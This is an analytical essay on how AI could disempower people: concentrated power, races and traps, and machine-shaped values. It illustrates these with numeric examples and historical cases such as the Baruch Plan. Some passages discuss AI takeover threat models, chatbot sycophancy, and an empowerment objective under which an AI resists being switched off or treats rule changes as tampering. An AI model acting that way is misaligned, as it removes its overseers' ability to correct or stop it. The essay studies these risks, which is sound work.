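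Developers can make chatbots less sycophantic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations seeking personal guidance, and in 25 percent of those about relationships. It gave in more often when users argued with it. Anthropic then trained new models on invented conversations about relationships. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in a test based on real conversations in which Claude had been sycophantic, although other changes to the model may have contributed.

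A frank chatbot can still take over a person's decisions. To restore her influence, it would have to find out what she wants before it drafts a message, and give reasons she can check for herself. She may find this tiresome and switch to a chatbot that just writes the message. Sharma and colleagues suggest training models on how users fare in the long run instead of how pleased they are at the time. Developers would need to ask people weeks later whether they were still glad they had followed the advice. Anthropic has called follow-up interviews a promising way to find out.

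## How the three forms differ

The table shortens the answers to the five questions to a few words for each case.

| Case | Who loses influence? | Who gains it? | Does anyone want the outcome? | Coerced or displaced? | What would restore influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated power:** a coup with the help of AI | Nearly everyone | The plotters | The plotters do | First displaced, then coerced | AI that refuses illegal orders, and no single person in command of it |
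| **Concentrated power:** states that don't need citizens' work | People who live from their work | Rulers and owners | Often nobody at first | Displaced, sometimes coerced later | Something the government cannot take away or do without |
| **Collective loss of steering:** the AI race | Developers, governments and the public | Usually no one | Few want the pace, but some want to win | Neither, but rivals put pressure on one another | A verified agreement with penalties |
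| **Collective loss of steering:** models trained to win an audience | Buyers, voters, readers and honest sellers | No one for long, except election winners | Some dishonest sellers | Neither | Rules that make lying unprofitable for everyone |
| **Human values losing influence:** machine-made culture | Artists first, perhaps humanity in the end | AI companies, AI systems or no one | Few people | Displaced | Models that keep learning from what people think |
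| **Human values losing influence:** chatbots that judge and decide | Mainly users in distress or with nobody else to ask | Usually no one | Users want the answers | Users replace their own judgement | Chatbots that ask what users want and give reasons they can check |

Whether people are coerced or displaced does not distinguish the three forms. Machines displace soldiers before a coup and songwriters in a machine-made culture, though a coup and a change in musical taste are otherwise very different. Who wants the outcome does not distinguish the forms either, because in most of the cases the outcome is useful to somebody.

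Concentrated power concerns how influence is distributed. In a coup or an oil state, some people still decide what happens, but a few of them have nearly all the influence. Collective loss of steering, as in the AI race and the dishonest market, concerns whether anyone has influence over the outcome at all. The third form, human values losing influence, concerns where the values behind people's requests come from, even if people in a machine-made culture get exactly the songs and stories they ask for.

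### Three owners and a forest

A small example can show these differences in numbers. Ana, Ben and Chloe own a forest and must decide what percentage of its trees to keep. Ana wants to keep 40%, Ben 60% and Chloe 80%. The percentage they keep is an average of the three wishes, weighted by how much each owner counts, with weights that add up to 1.

With equal weights, they keep 60 percent. The result rises by 3.3 if only Ben's wish rises by 10, and by 10 if all three wishes do.

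Suppose Ana takes control, so that her weight is 0.98 and the others have 0.01 each. They keep 40.6 percent (0.98 × 40 + 0.01 × 60 + 0.01 × 80), close to the 40 percent Ana wants. A rise of 10 in Ben's wish moves the result by only 0.1. But if all three wishes rise by 10, the result still rises by 10, because Ana's wish is one of the three. Someone who looked only at the owners as a group would conclude that they had lost no influence.

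In a trap, no one makes a joint decision. Each owner can fell trees at any time, and each expects the others to take whatever she leaves standing. They go on felling until only 10 percent is left, on slopes too steep to log. All of them would prefer 60 percent, including Ana, whose wish of 40 is closer to 60 than to 10. Yet a rise of 10 in Ben's wish changes nothing, and neither does a rise of 10 in everyone's. Once they sign a binding agreement to keep the average of their wishes, the same changes move the result by 3.3 and 10 again. (The zeros hold only for modest changes. If all three lost interest in timber, the felling would stop without an agreement.)

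In the final case, the owners have equal weights and a working agreement, but a machine supplies 90 percent of each wish. The machine recommends keeping 20 percent. Ana's own values would still lead her to 40, but she now wants 22 (0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 20). Ben wants 24 and Chloe 26, so the owners keep 24 percent. They disagree much less than before, and each gets nearly what they want. The result still moves by 10 points if everyone's wishes shift by 10, but it moves by only 1 point if everyone's own values shift by 10.

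| | Ben's wish shifts by 10 | Everyone's wishes shift by 10 | Everyone's own values shift by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Ana in control | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Trap without an agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wishes 90% machine-supplied | 3.3 | 10 | 1 |

Each kind of loss leaves a different pattern, and each is easy to miss with the wrong test. Comparing what the owners say they want with what they get would expose the trap, since they want far more forest than they get. It would also expose Ana's takeover, provided someone asked Ben and Chloe, but it would not reveal how the machine influenced what the owners want.

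"Own values" is a simplification, because nobody develops their values alone. If Ben got 90 percent of his values from his parents and teachers, he has less influence of his own, but other people still have the influence he lacks.

### When an AI system takes power for itself

An AI system might seize power for its own ends and leave no human in charge. In the forest, this would give the machine a weight of 1 and the owners a weight of 0. As in the trap, no change in the owners' wishes would affect the result. The two cases differ because a binding agreement among the three owners would restore their influence in the trap but not after a takeover, when the machine would decide even if they all agreed.

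An AI takeover is a case of concentrated power, because an AI system that makes choices is an actor and has gained the influence that everyone else lost. Human values usually lose influence too. A human dictator's ambitions are at least human, and he may share his subjects' fondness for children or music. An AI system's goals might have no such connection to human values, or might be a distorted version of what its developers intended. The extent of the loss depends on those goals. If an AI ruler sincerely pursued what people want, their values would still shape what happens, but they would have no control.

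Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that humans don't necessarily lose power when machines gain it, because "power" has two meanings. Power over someone is the ability to get that person to do what she otherwise wouldn't. Power to do things is the capacity to act in many ways. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and gains power to do things, but her patients gain it too. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because money, computing and technology help with almost any goal. That is a reason for the systems to seek power to do things, which need not come at anyone's expense.

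Bales then looks for the missing steps. An AI system might want power over people to make them work for it, or to prevent them from shutting it down. These reasons would lead it to take control only if its abilities fell within a range he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system could not control people, while a very strong one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. Systems may pass through this zone as they improve, or the zone may not exist, because any system able to control people might already have no need to.

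Even within the zone, force may not be the best method. Countries often trade for the products of one another's labour because war harms even the winner. An AI system that attacked people could expect them to fight back with whatever other AI systems they controlled, so it might do better to pay people for their labour. Bales accepts that an employer can also dominate its workers, but the argument then has to explain how economic dependence becomes disempowerment.

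An AI system could also disempower people outside the Goldilocks zone, by taking the land and energy they need, even if its goals did not concern human behaviour. This depends mainly on the scope of its goals. A system whose task is to advise on one share purchase in the next minute needs very little, while one whose task is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, could always use more resources. Whether future systems will have unlimited goals is an empirical question, and Bales thought in 2024 that the arguments for expecting them were speculative. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that AI agents can do serious damage nobody asked for, but it is weaker evidence of unlimited goals, since an agent can also do such damage while pursuing a limited one.

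### Factory farming

Humans can also fully control a practice that many of them say they oppose. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimates that about 99 percent of farmed animals in the United States live in factory farms. In its 2017 survey, 49 percent of American adults supported a ban on such farms. In a 2023 Eurobarometer survey, 84 percent of EU citizens said their country should protect farmed animals better.

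An economist might reply that purchases reveal people's true preferences more reliably than statements do. People who tell a pollster that they care about hens go on to buy the cheapest eggs. On this view, their values do shape the outcome, but those values differ from the ones they profess.

Purchases are not a perfect guide either, because each shopper chooses only for herself. Suppose 100 shoppers each buy the eggs of one hen. Eggs from an uncaged hen cost $1 more, and each shopper values each hen's release at 5 cents, no matter who pays for it. A shopper acting alone would pay $1 for something she values at 5 cents, so she buys the cheaper eggs. If a law made everyone pay the extra $1, each shopper would get something she values at $5 (100 × 5 cents), so all 100 would vote for the law.

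Some shoppers also don't know what they are buying. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 75 percent said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. That is very hard to reconcile with the estimate that 99 percent of farmed animals live in factory farms, unless people have a generous idea of humane treatment. These shoppers are like the woman who chose a silicone case and received a plastic one.

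Votes are better evidence than purchases, since the result binds everyone. In 2018 nearly 63 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small enclosures. But in 2022 almost the same share of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end intensive livestock farming within 25 years. In 2024 about 85 percent of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large livestock farms, which would have closed local businesses. Many people apparently want farm animals to have larger cages or no cages, but far fewer will accept an end to intensive farming once they have to weigh its costs.

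Factory farming is therefore partly a trap and partly a result that majorities accept. It does not fit the third form, because the appetite for cheap meat did not come from machines. That appetite is as human as sympathy for animals, and has so far had more effect. Disempowerment also requires a loss, and sympathy for animals may never have had much more influence than it has now. The animals have no say at all, but disempowerment as defined here concerns people and their values. Keeping power widely distributed and in human hands would not guarantee any change to these farms.

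### Dystopias that none, some or most people want

Ord (2020) divides the subject differently in *The precipice*. He describes unrecoverable dystopias, in which civilisation survives but is locked into a form with little or no value. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, he sorts these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. An undesired dystopia is one that nobody wants, an enforced dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, and a desired dystopia is one that most people want.

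These kinds of dystopia seem at first to match the three forms. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes an enforced dystopia, in which a ruling party has all the power. For an undesired dystopia, the EA Forum uses Scott Alexander's example of a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but each obeys because the others would kill anyone who stopped.

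A desired dystopia is harder to imagine, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes one. In his example, people in an advanced society gradually hand their activities to machines, or to digital copies of themselves, that turn out not to be conscious. The society might be brilliant and productive, and its inhabitants might insist that their lives were going well, but none of them would experience anything.

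The match fails because Ord asks who wants a terrible outcome, whereas the three forms concern who or what determines an outcome, terrible or not. A kind and competent dictator concentrates power without creating a dystopia. If his subjects adored him and he led them into a worthless future, they would be living in a desired dystopia under concentrated power. People could also reach a desired dystopia by following wholly human values, for example by freely choosing constant pleasure and giving up everything else.

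Judging what counts as a dystopia also requires a theory of what is good. If the aim is to create as much happiness as physically possible, a permanent world in which everyone lived like the richest people today might count as a dystopia, because it would fall so far short of what humanity could achieve. To someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering, Bostrom's unconscious society might not be a catastrophe. People can use the three forms without settling this dispute, since they can agree that Ana decides everything without agreeing on how many trees she ought to keep. For the same reason, the division does not identify which losses are worst.

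### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales divides disempowerment by what people lose to AI systems. People suffer domination if someone has illegitimate power over them, and incapacitation if they can no longer build good lives for themselves, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do. Humanity suffers disenfranchisement to the extent that humans no longer influence the shape of civilisation.

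Concentrated power often involves domination, but Bales's categories also distinguish between its victims by how incapacitated they are. Saudi citizens have little say over their government but live comfortably, so they are far less incapacitated than a prisoner in a labour camp. Domination may not require the ruler to do anything. On a view Bales takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, the ability to interfere is enough, so Ana could dominate Ben even if she always did what he asked, because he would get his way only if she allowed it.

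The largest difference concerns dictators. Bales does not count a human dictator as disenfranchising humanity, because one human still shapes civilisation. This makes sense when comparing human control with AI control, but it would do little to reassure Ben and Chloe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) has a similar difficulty. It defines permanent human disempowerment as humanity's lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, along with any realistic way to regain it. This definition concerns humanity as a whole, so it does not specify how people share any remaining influence.

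Bales's definition of disenfranchisement excludes AI systems that shape people's beliefs and preferences, although he notes in passing that they raise similar issues. In the forest example, people would still be making the decision even if machines had supplied 90 percent of their wishes. The loss of human-originated values is meant to describe this situation.

Bales's category captures a case that the three forms might obscure. Suppose AI systems leave Earth to humanity and build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People could live well, govern themselves fairly and keep their own culture, while having no say in almost everything the AI civilisation did. Whether this is disempowerment depends partly on whether people would otherwise have had a say in what happened beyond Earth. Bales leaves the question somewhat open.

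The table applies all three divisions to a few imaginary worlds.

| World | Form of disempowerment | For Ord | For Bales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hated dictator ruins it | Concentrated power | Enforced dystopia | Domination, but not disenfranchisement |
| A kind dictator runs it well | Concentrated power | No dystopia | Domination if his power is illegitimate |
| Everyone obeys the electric-shock rules | Collective loss of steering | Undesired dystopia | Mainly incapacitation |
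| Machines supply contented people's wishes | Human values losing influence | Desired dystopia, if life there has little value | Not disenfranchisement |
| AI systems run the galaxy and people run Earth | Concentrated power, perhaps with human values losing influence | Depends on how good the galaxy is | Disenfranchisement without incapacitation |

### Economy, culture and state

Kulveit and colleagues divide their subject by the domain in which people lose influence. This helps identify who might act, since a labour ministry and a broadcasting regulator have different powers. It is less helpful for deciding what they should do, because all three forms can occur in a single domain and need different remedies there. Within the state, courts and legislators can restrain a president who commands the AI, but an arms race between two governments calls for a treaty. Neither remedy restores the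 influence of citizens' views on rules that AI systems draft from one another's precedents.

### Overlaps and gaps

One society can suffer several of these losses at once. Suppose Ana's wishes have a weight of 0.98, Ben's have a weight of 0.01, and the machine supplies 90 percent of everyone's wishes. A shift of 10 in Ana's own values then moves the result by 0.98, while the same shift in Ben's moves it by 0.01. Ben has lost influence to Ana, and both have lost influence to the machine. Similarly, two dictators can trap each other in an arms race. Each has all the power at home but cannot end the race alone, so their subjects would need both a change of government and a treaty.

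Some losses fit none of the three forms. If a fire destroys the forest, its owners can still be equal, united and hold their own values, but they have no forest left to make decisions about. Sienicki and Sienicki accordingly treat the irreversible collapse of civilisation as separate from disempowerment, though they expect the two to overlap.

People can also lose influence because they no longer understand the effects of their decisions. Bales mentions that AI might make the world so complex that humans struggle to shape it. For example, a parliament's tax laws might interact with millions of automated contracts. Its members could have equal votes and reach an agreement, but nobody could predict whether a tax cut would raise or lower rents. No one would have taken their power, a treaty wouldn't help, and their values would remain their own.

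People can also keep influence after they die by locking in their values. Suppose the owners' grandparents built a machine that keeps exactly 70 percent of the forest forever and that nobody can switch off. The result comes from a human value, but the living owners cannot influence it. This could be called concentrated power, with the grandparents as the few who hold it, but they can no longer change their minds or listen to complaints.

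The three forms are therefore more useful as questions to ask about a situation than as categories. Someone studying a new AI system can ask how it changes the weight each person's wishes carry, whether people could still reach an agreement and carry it out, and how far their wishes remain their own. She would also have to ask whether people understand their choices and still have good ones.

### Why AI use is a poor measure

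AI use is the easiest thing to count. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website inspired by the idea of gradual disempowerment, gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. Such figures can show where people are handing over work, but not whether those people have lost influence.

An AI system could ask Ana, Ben and Chloe what they want, calculate the average and manage the forest accordingly. AI would then do all the work of managing the forest, but a shift of 10 in everyone's wishes would still move the result by 10. The felling trap involves no AI, yet the owners' influence in it is zero. If the AI system helped the owners negotiate their agreement, AI use and human influence would both rise.

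David Duvenaud makes the same point about whole societies in his 80,000 Hours interview, where he says that "good empowerment looks a lot like bad disempowerment". He had once suggested the rate of sexually transmitted disease as an indicator. A sharp fall might mean that people had withdrawn into virtual reality and stopped meeting one another, but it might also mean that doctors had made a breakthrough or that people had found new kinds of more fulfilling relationships.

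How often people overrule AI is a more promising indicator. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) suggests tracking it over time, along with how long people have to decide and how many kinds of decision AI can make. But the override rate alone doesn't show how much influence people have. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad. One official finds and rejects all 50. Another rejects 50 recommendations at random and, on average, catches between two and three of the bad ones. Both override 5 percent of the recommendations, but only the first uses judgement. If the system improves and makes only ten bad recommendations in 1,000, the careful official's rate will fall to 1 percent without any loss of influence.

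An indicator may also become unreliable when a lot depends on it. Duvenaud gives the example of measuring whether humans receive more than a tenth of GDP. He expects hybrids of humans and AI to claim to be human. If they succeeded, the official human share could stay high while most of the money went to machines. Their claim might even be justified, so people would disagree about the statistic because they disagreed about who counts as human.

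### Counting options and decisive groups

Researchers have tried to define empowerment mathematically. An older approach, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In the simplest case, where each action has one guaranteed result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. Someone who can open any of four doors has 2 bits of empowerment, but 0 bits if three of the doors are locked.

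Measuring a person's options in bits helps detect restrictions, but it doesn't show whether she can use those options to get what she wants. A remote control with eight unmarked buttons that do eight different things gives her 3 bits, compared with 2 bits for four doors that lead to different places, even though she can't use the remote to get what she wants. The measure also doesn't change if a machine persuades her to want whatever is behind the first door.

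*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a different measure of people's total power, meant to guide AI systems. A system that followed it would try to increase human power and share it fairly between people and over time. The paper concedes that such a system might also manipulate people's beliefs, redistribute power among them, and sometimes refuse to let anyone pause or destroy it. A measure can therefore be useful in a report but dangerous as an AI system's goal. If the measure of people's power were higher while the system kept running, the system would have a reason to resist being switched off, even though switching it off is itself an exercise of human power.

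*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures how much an AI adviser disempowers one person who relies on it. Her disempowerment is the value she could have achieved alone minus the value she can expect with the adviser, both judged by the goals she had at the start. Suppose she is looking for a job and would have found one worth 70 on her own. If the adviser leads her to one worth 55, her disempowerment is 15. If it leads her to one worth 85, her disempowerment is −15, which means the adviser has empowered her.

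The paper distinguishes a person who keeps her original goals but can't pursue them from one who is free to act but whose goals have changed. It analyses the first case and leaves the second for later work. The second is harder because judging her by her original goals makes every change of mind suspect, even one that followed from a good argument, while judging her by her new goals makes none suspect. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for distorted value judgements in transcripts.

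Groups need a different measure. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and membership of the minimal ones.

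In a council of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people, so the humans can decide on their own only if all three agree. If AI systems take a third seat, they can decide without any human, and the two remaining people can no longer decide anything on their own. The third seat ends the humans' ability to decide, even though it raises the AI share of seats by less than the first two together did.

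The same method applies to concentrated power among people, since a dictator is a decisive coalition of one. Moon and Boudreaux identify an extreme end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A club that makes every decision unanimously also fits that description, because only its whole membership is decisive. The club and the dictatorship differ in the coalition's size and members.

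Boudreaux considers AI control of the agenda the most subtle way for humans to lose agency, and counting council seats would not detect it. Suppose the council has five human members, and an AI system reads 20 proposals and forwards three. All ten minimal coalitions are still human, but they can choose only among those three. The councillors would not know what had been left out, so an auditor would need to see the rejected proposals and ask the council whether it would have preferred any of them. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions, much as developers already test models for their usefulness in cyberattacks.

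None of this directly detects a trap, since each government in an arms race may have healthy decisive coalitions at home. To find a trap, researchers have to ask the participants what they would accept if the others were bound too, and compare that with what they are doing.

### An index of gradual disempowerment

Some measures apply to only one of the three forms. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes an aggregate index of how unequally power is spread among the people and organisations that shape AI. The index suits concentrated power well, but a perfectly equal score would not show that the participants could slow an AI race or that their values were their own.

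The Gradual Disempowerment Index has a wider aim, which is to turn claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" into concrete questions that experts and experienced forecasters can put probabilities on. Sceptics could then disagree by giving their own probabilities instead of writing a paper. Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working on the index with others.

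Influence is hard to measure because its definition requires knowing what a group wants and what would have happened if it had wanted something else. Three owners can state their wishes, but a country contains millions of people who disagree, and nobody can rerun its history with different opinions. Researchers could check whether policy followed when public opinion changed. They would also have to find out why opinion changed, because policy would follow opinion just as closely in a country where machines supplied people's opinions.

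By July 2026, Metaculus listed three indexes, and the Gradual Disempowerment Index was not among them. The closest was an AI Diffusion Index, whose 21 questions about how quickly society will adopt AI through 2030 again measure use. A 40-question index on threats to American democracy may better measure influence, though only in one country and mostly in its political institutions.

Even a good index of how people fare might give no warning, because people can be well off until their lack of influence matters. Duvenaud compares them to a turkey that takes each meal as further evidence of the farmer's good intentions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations also assess whether they could return decisions to humans if they had to, which requires keeping people with the necessary skills. A hospital could test this by having its staff plan a week's operations without AI. If they couldn't,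 the hospital would have found a dependence on AI that patient satisfaction would not reveal.

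## How one form leads to another and how remedies conflict

Collective loss of steering can lead to concentrated power when a race that nobody wanted leaves one government in charge of the others. Concentrated power can then lead to human values losing influence if the ruler loses control to the machines that keep him in power. A remedy for one form may also lead to another.

### A race that someone wins

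*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how an AI race could replace today's international system, in which no state rules the others, with a hierarchy under the winner. President Trump has expressed a similar expectation: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

A small lead could grow once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Suppose the leading country has AI of strength 100 and its rival has AI of strength 90, and each generation improves on the last by a percentage equal to the last one's strength. The leader's next three generations have strengths of 200, 600 and 4,200, while the rival's have 171, 463 and 2,611. The rival has fallen from 90 to 62 percent of the leader's strength without making a mistake. If both had improved by the same percentage each time, the rival would have stayed at 90 percent.

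The leader would then have to turn better AI into control over other states, which is the most doubtful step. Rendall and colleagues cite fears that AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines and missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. But the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if the attacker had superintelligence, and others expect spies to steal the leader's advances before they matter. Still, a government that fears losing its deterrent may act before it knows who is right. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, but they think it might risk war if that rival were clearly about to gain a decisive lead.

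Citizens of the country that wins an AI race could lose influence too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American victory would probably not preserve liberal democracy, partly because a race leaves too little time and openness for political oversight. The more power the winner is expected to gain, the stronger this argument is. If an AI system could subdue a nuclear-armed state, it is hard to see how Congress could restrain whoever commanded it.

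### Rulers who delegate to keep up

Suppose several dictators emerge from the race, each with obedient AI and each afraid of the others. At first, each dictator reads his systems' recommendations before approving them. If he can read 50 a day and the systems make 100, he checks half of them. Once they make 100,000, he checks one in 2,000. He could slow the systems down, but a rival who doesn't wait for human approval would react faster in a crisis. Eventually he approves whole strategies that he doesn't understand, and his wishes have little effect on what his army does. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear missiles. Rendall and colleagues think such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

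Davidson, who studied AI-enabled coups, doubts that this would happen to people at the very top. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that only a few dozen people would have to agree to compete less. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so the agreement could hold, and if their AI was aligned, it could warn them truthfully that they were about to lose control. At worst, they could sit in bunkers while their AI systems competed, and take charge of the results later. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

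Defenders of the hypothesis reply that people can keep formal authority after losing real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't set the taxes or decide how to spend them. This comparison only partly supports their case, because English kings knew they were losing power. Charles I was executed in 1649 and James II was deposed in 1688, which gave later kings good reason to yield peacefully.

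A ruler might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which his AI does as it pleases. Each ruler who accepts gains an immediate advantage, which pressures the others to accept too. Davidson's objection is still good if the AI systems are reliably aligned with the ruler, since he can then delegate to them as he would to an excellent general. It is weaker if the systems are slightly misaligned and competition leaves him no time to discover it.

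### Values that outlast their authors

A small group that controls the most powerful AI can decide which values it follows. Suppose that in 2035 a ruling council trains its systems to block any law that would give AI systems legal rights. The systems draft legislation, advise judges and help train their successors, which they test to make sure they follow the same rule. By 2080 most people have concluded that some AI systems can suffer. The council's surviving members agree, but the systems treat any attempt to change the rule as tampering. Concentrated power has caused everyone's present values to lose influence, including those of the council's own members.

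The rule may not have been quite what the council wanted. *Human empowerment in an AI society* warns that the preferences developers install in an AI system will probably be a simplified version of what they value, and that this version could get "stuck". A council can correct a badly worded law after seeing its effects, unless the law prevents the council from changing it.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that people may be out of practice by the time they want to object. If institutions stop deliberating because AI is faster, they lose the experts and habits they would need to challenge it. He supports this with a computer simulation, which shows what follows from his assumptions but not how likely they are to be true.

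### A culture that no longer objects

The last sequence starts with people's beliefs. Davidson describes it in the same notes, as the strongest version he can find of a hypothesis he largely doubts. About 20 leading AI companies compete, and imperfectly aligned AI gives its users an advantage over people who hold back. Its users come to believe they are right to use it. They say that an AI system's own projects are a fine use of resources, even if those projects achieve nothing anyone values, and that nobody can be expected to care what happens in 20 years. Many choose AI systems that play down the dangers. They treat warnings as an attack on their status, and those who continue to warn of the dangers control less and less of the economy.

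Such a culture would make both other forms harder to resist. Voters who see a slowdown as hostility to progress will not support a treaty to end an AI race. Soldiers and officials who believe AI-run government is wiser than elected government will be less likely to refuse a president who asks them to help put his AI systems in charge.

Davidson also gives a reason to doubt this. People who let AI exploit them will visibly do badly, while those who use it to live well will gain status, and others will copy them. People who prefer human control might also need only a small share of the world's AI to produce films and arguments as engaging as the other side's. Both replies assume that people can still recognise a life that is going well. That assumption is reasonable when someone neglects her children to talk to a chatbot, but less so when a change makes nearly everyone richer for 30 years before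 harming them.

### Disempowerment spirals

*Disempowerment spirals* (Douglas and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) explains why people might not stop a process like this even if it became very bad. In such a spiral, a threat weakens people's capacity to respond to it, which lets the threat grow and weaken them further. For example, a criminal gang taking over a city intimidates witnesses and bribes the police, so each crime makes the next one harder to prosecute.

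Douglas and Cotton-Barratt divide the capacity to respond into reasoning, implementation and coordination. A society whose culture has shifted in AI's favour could lose all three. People who get their news from AI systems that play down the risks struggle to notice the problem or work out what would help. A government that has replaced its experts with software finds it hard to carry out a decision to use less AI. If half the country takes every warning as an insult, the people who do understand the problem cannot win a majority. Each failure leaves more decisions to AI, which makes the next attempt harder.

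The point of no return can come long before people are powerless. Suppose a threat has a strength between 0 and 100, and society's capacity to respond is 100 minus that strength. Each year the threat grows by 20 percent, and society then reduces it by a tenth of the capacity it had at the start of the year. A threat of 30 grows to 36, but society cuts it by 7, to 29, and eliminates it in the ninth year. A threat of 37 grows to 44.4, and society cuts it by only 6.3, to 38.1. By the twelfth year society has no capacity left. The point of no return is a threat of about 33, when society still has two-thirds of its capacity.

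Readers of the essay objected that people usually react once a threat starts to hurt them. Americans paid little attention to airport security before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but afterwards their government built an enormous surveillance system. Many people already distrust AI. Jedlička also expects losses to provoke resistance. Davidson argues that people who lose influence slowly will also have time to understand the problem and better AI to help them respond, so most of the work could wait.

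In the example, a public alarm that doubled society's effort would move the turning point from 33 to 50. People who reacted when the threat was at 40 would defeat it, but those who reacted at 60 would fail with the same effort. The objection is therefore strong for harms that people can see early, such as mass layoffs, and weaker for cultural change, which has no single alarming event like the attacks of 2001. The reaction to those attacks also gave the state more power over its citizens, so a frightened public may escape one form of disempowerment by accepting another.

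Douglas and Cotton-Barratt admit that they have no tight argument that most threats to humanity's future take this form. If most do, it makes more sense to contain problems early than to plan for the final stage.

### The Baruch Plan

An authority that can stop every country from racing needs power over all of them. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed such an authority for atomic energy.

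The idea came from a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of its report. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that the committee wanted an international body to own all uranium and thorium mines and oversee nuclear plants. Nobody can build an atomic bomb without such material, however much physics they know. The committee relied mainly on openness and cooperation instead of punishment. President Truman would not give up American bombs on those terms and sent Bernard Baruch, a veteran presidential adviser, to present a stricter version to the United Nations.

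In a speech on 14 June 1946, Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). It would manage all dangerous nuclear activities, license the rest, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. This would simplify inspection, because anyone else who ran a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose they claimed. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and hand over what it knew.

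Baruch estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, so punishment had to come quickly. But under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto such punishment. He insisted that no country should be able to use a veto to protect itself after breaking the agreement.

The Soviet Union saw the veto as its protection, because it expected America's allies to outvote it. It also did not want Western inspectors on its territory, and it disliked the order of the steps, because it would have had to accept international control while the United States still had bombs. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed disarmament first and controls afterwards. The United States would then have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

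The Soviet Union was building a bomb. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the Baruch Plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspections, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

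On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. OSTI's *International Control*, a US government history, describes the plan as dead by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and in the arms race that followed, the world's stock of warheads grew into the tens of thousands. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, regulates and inspects nuclear activities but doesn't own the world's mines and plants.

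The plan's failure is weak evidence about whether a better design could have worked, since both leaders seem to have wanted bombs more than an agreement. Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that radical schemes of this kind can attract broad support, but the support can be tenuous and cynical. Even sincere negotiators would have faced the problem behind the dispute over the veto. A great power could use a veto to block its own punishment, but removing the veto would have subjected the Soviet Union to a body that it expected its rivals to control.

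A similar problem would arise with AI. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence would be safer than any single actor. The coalition would spread power among its members, but China might see it much as Stalin saw Baruch's Authority.

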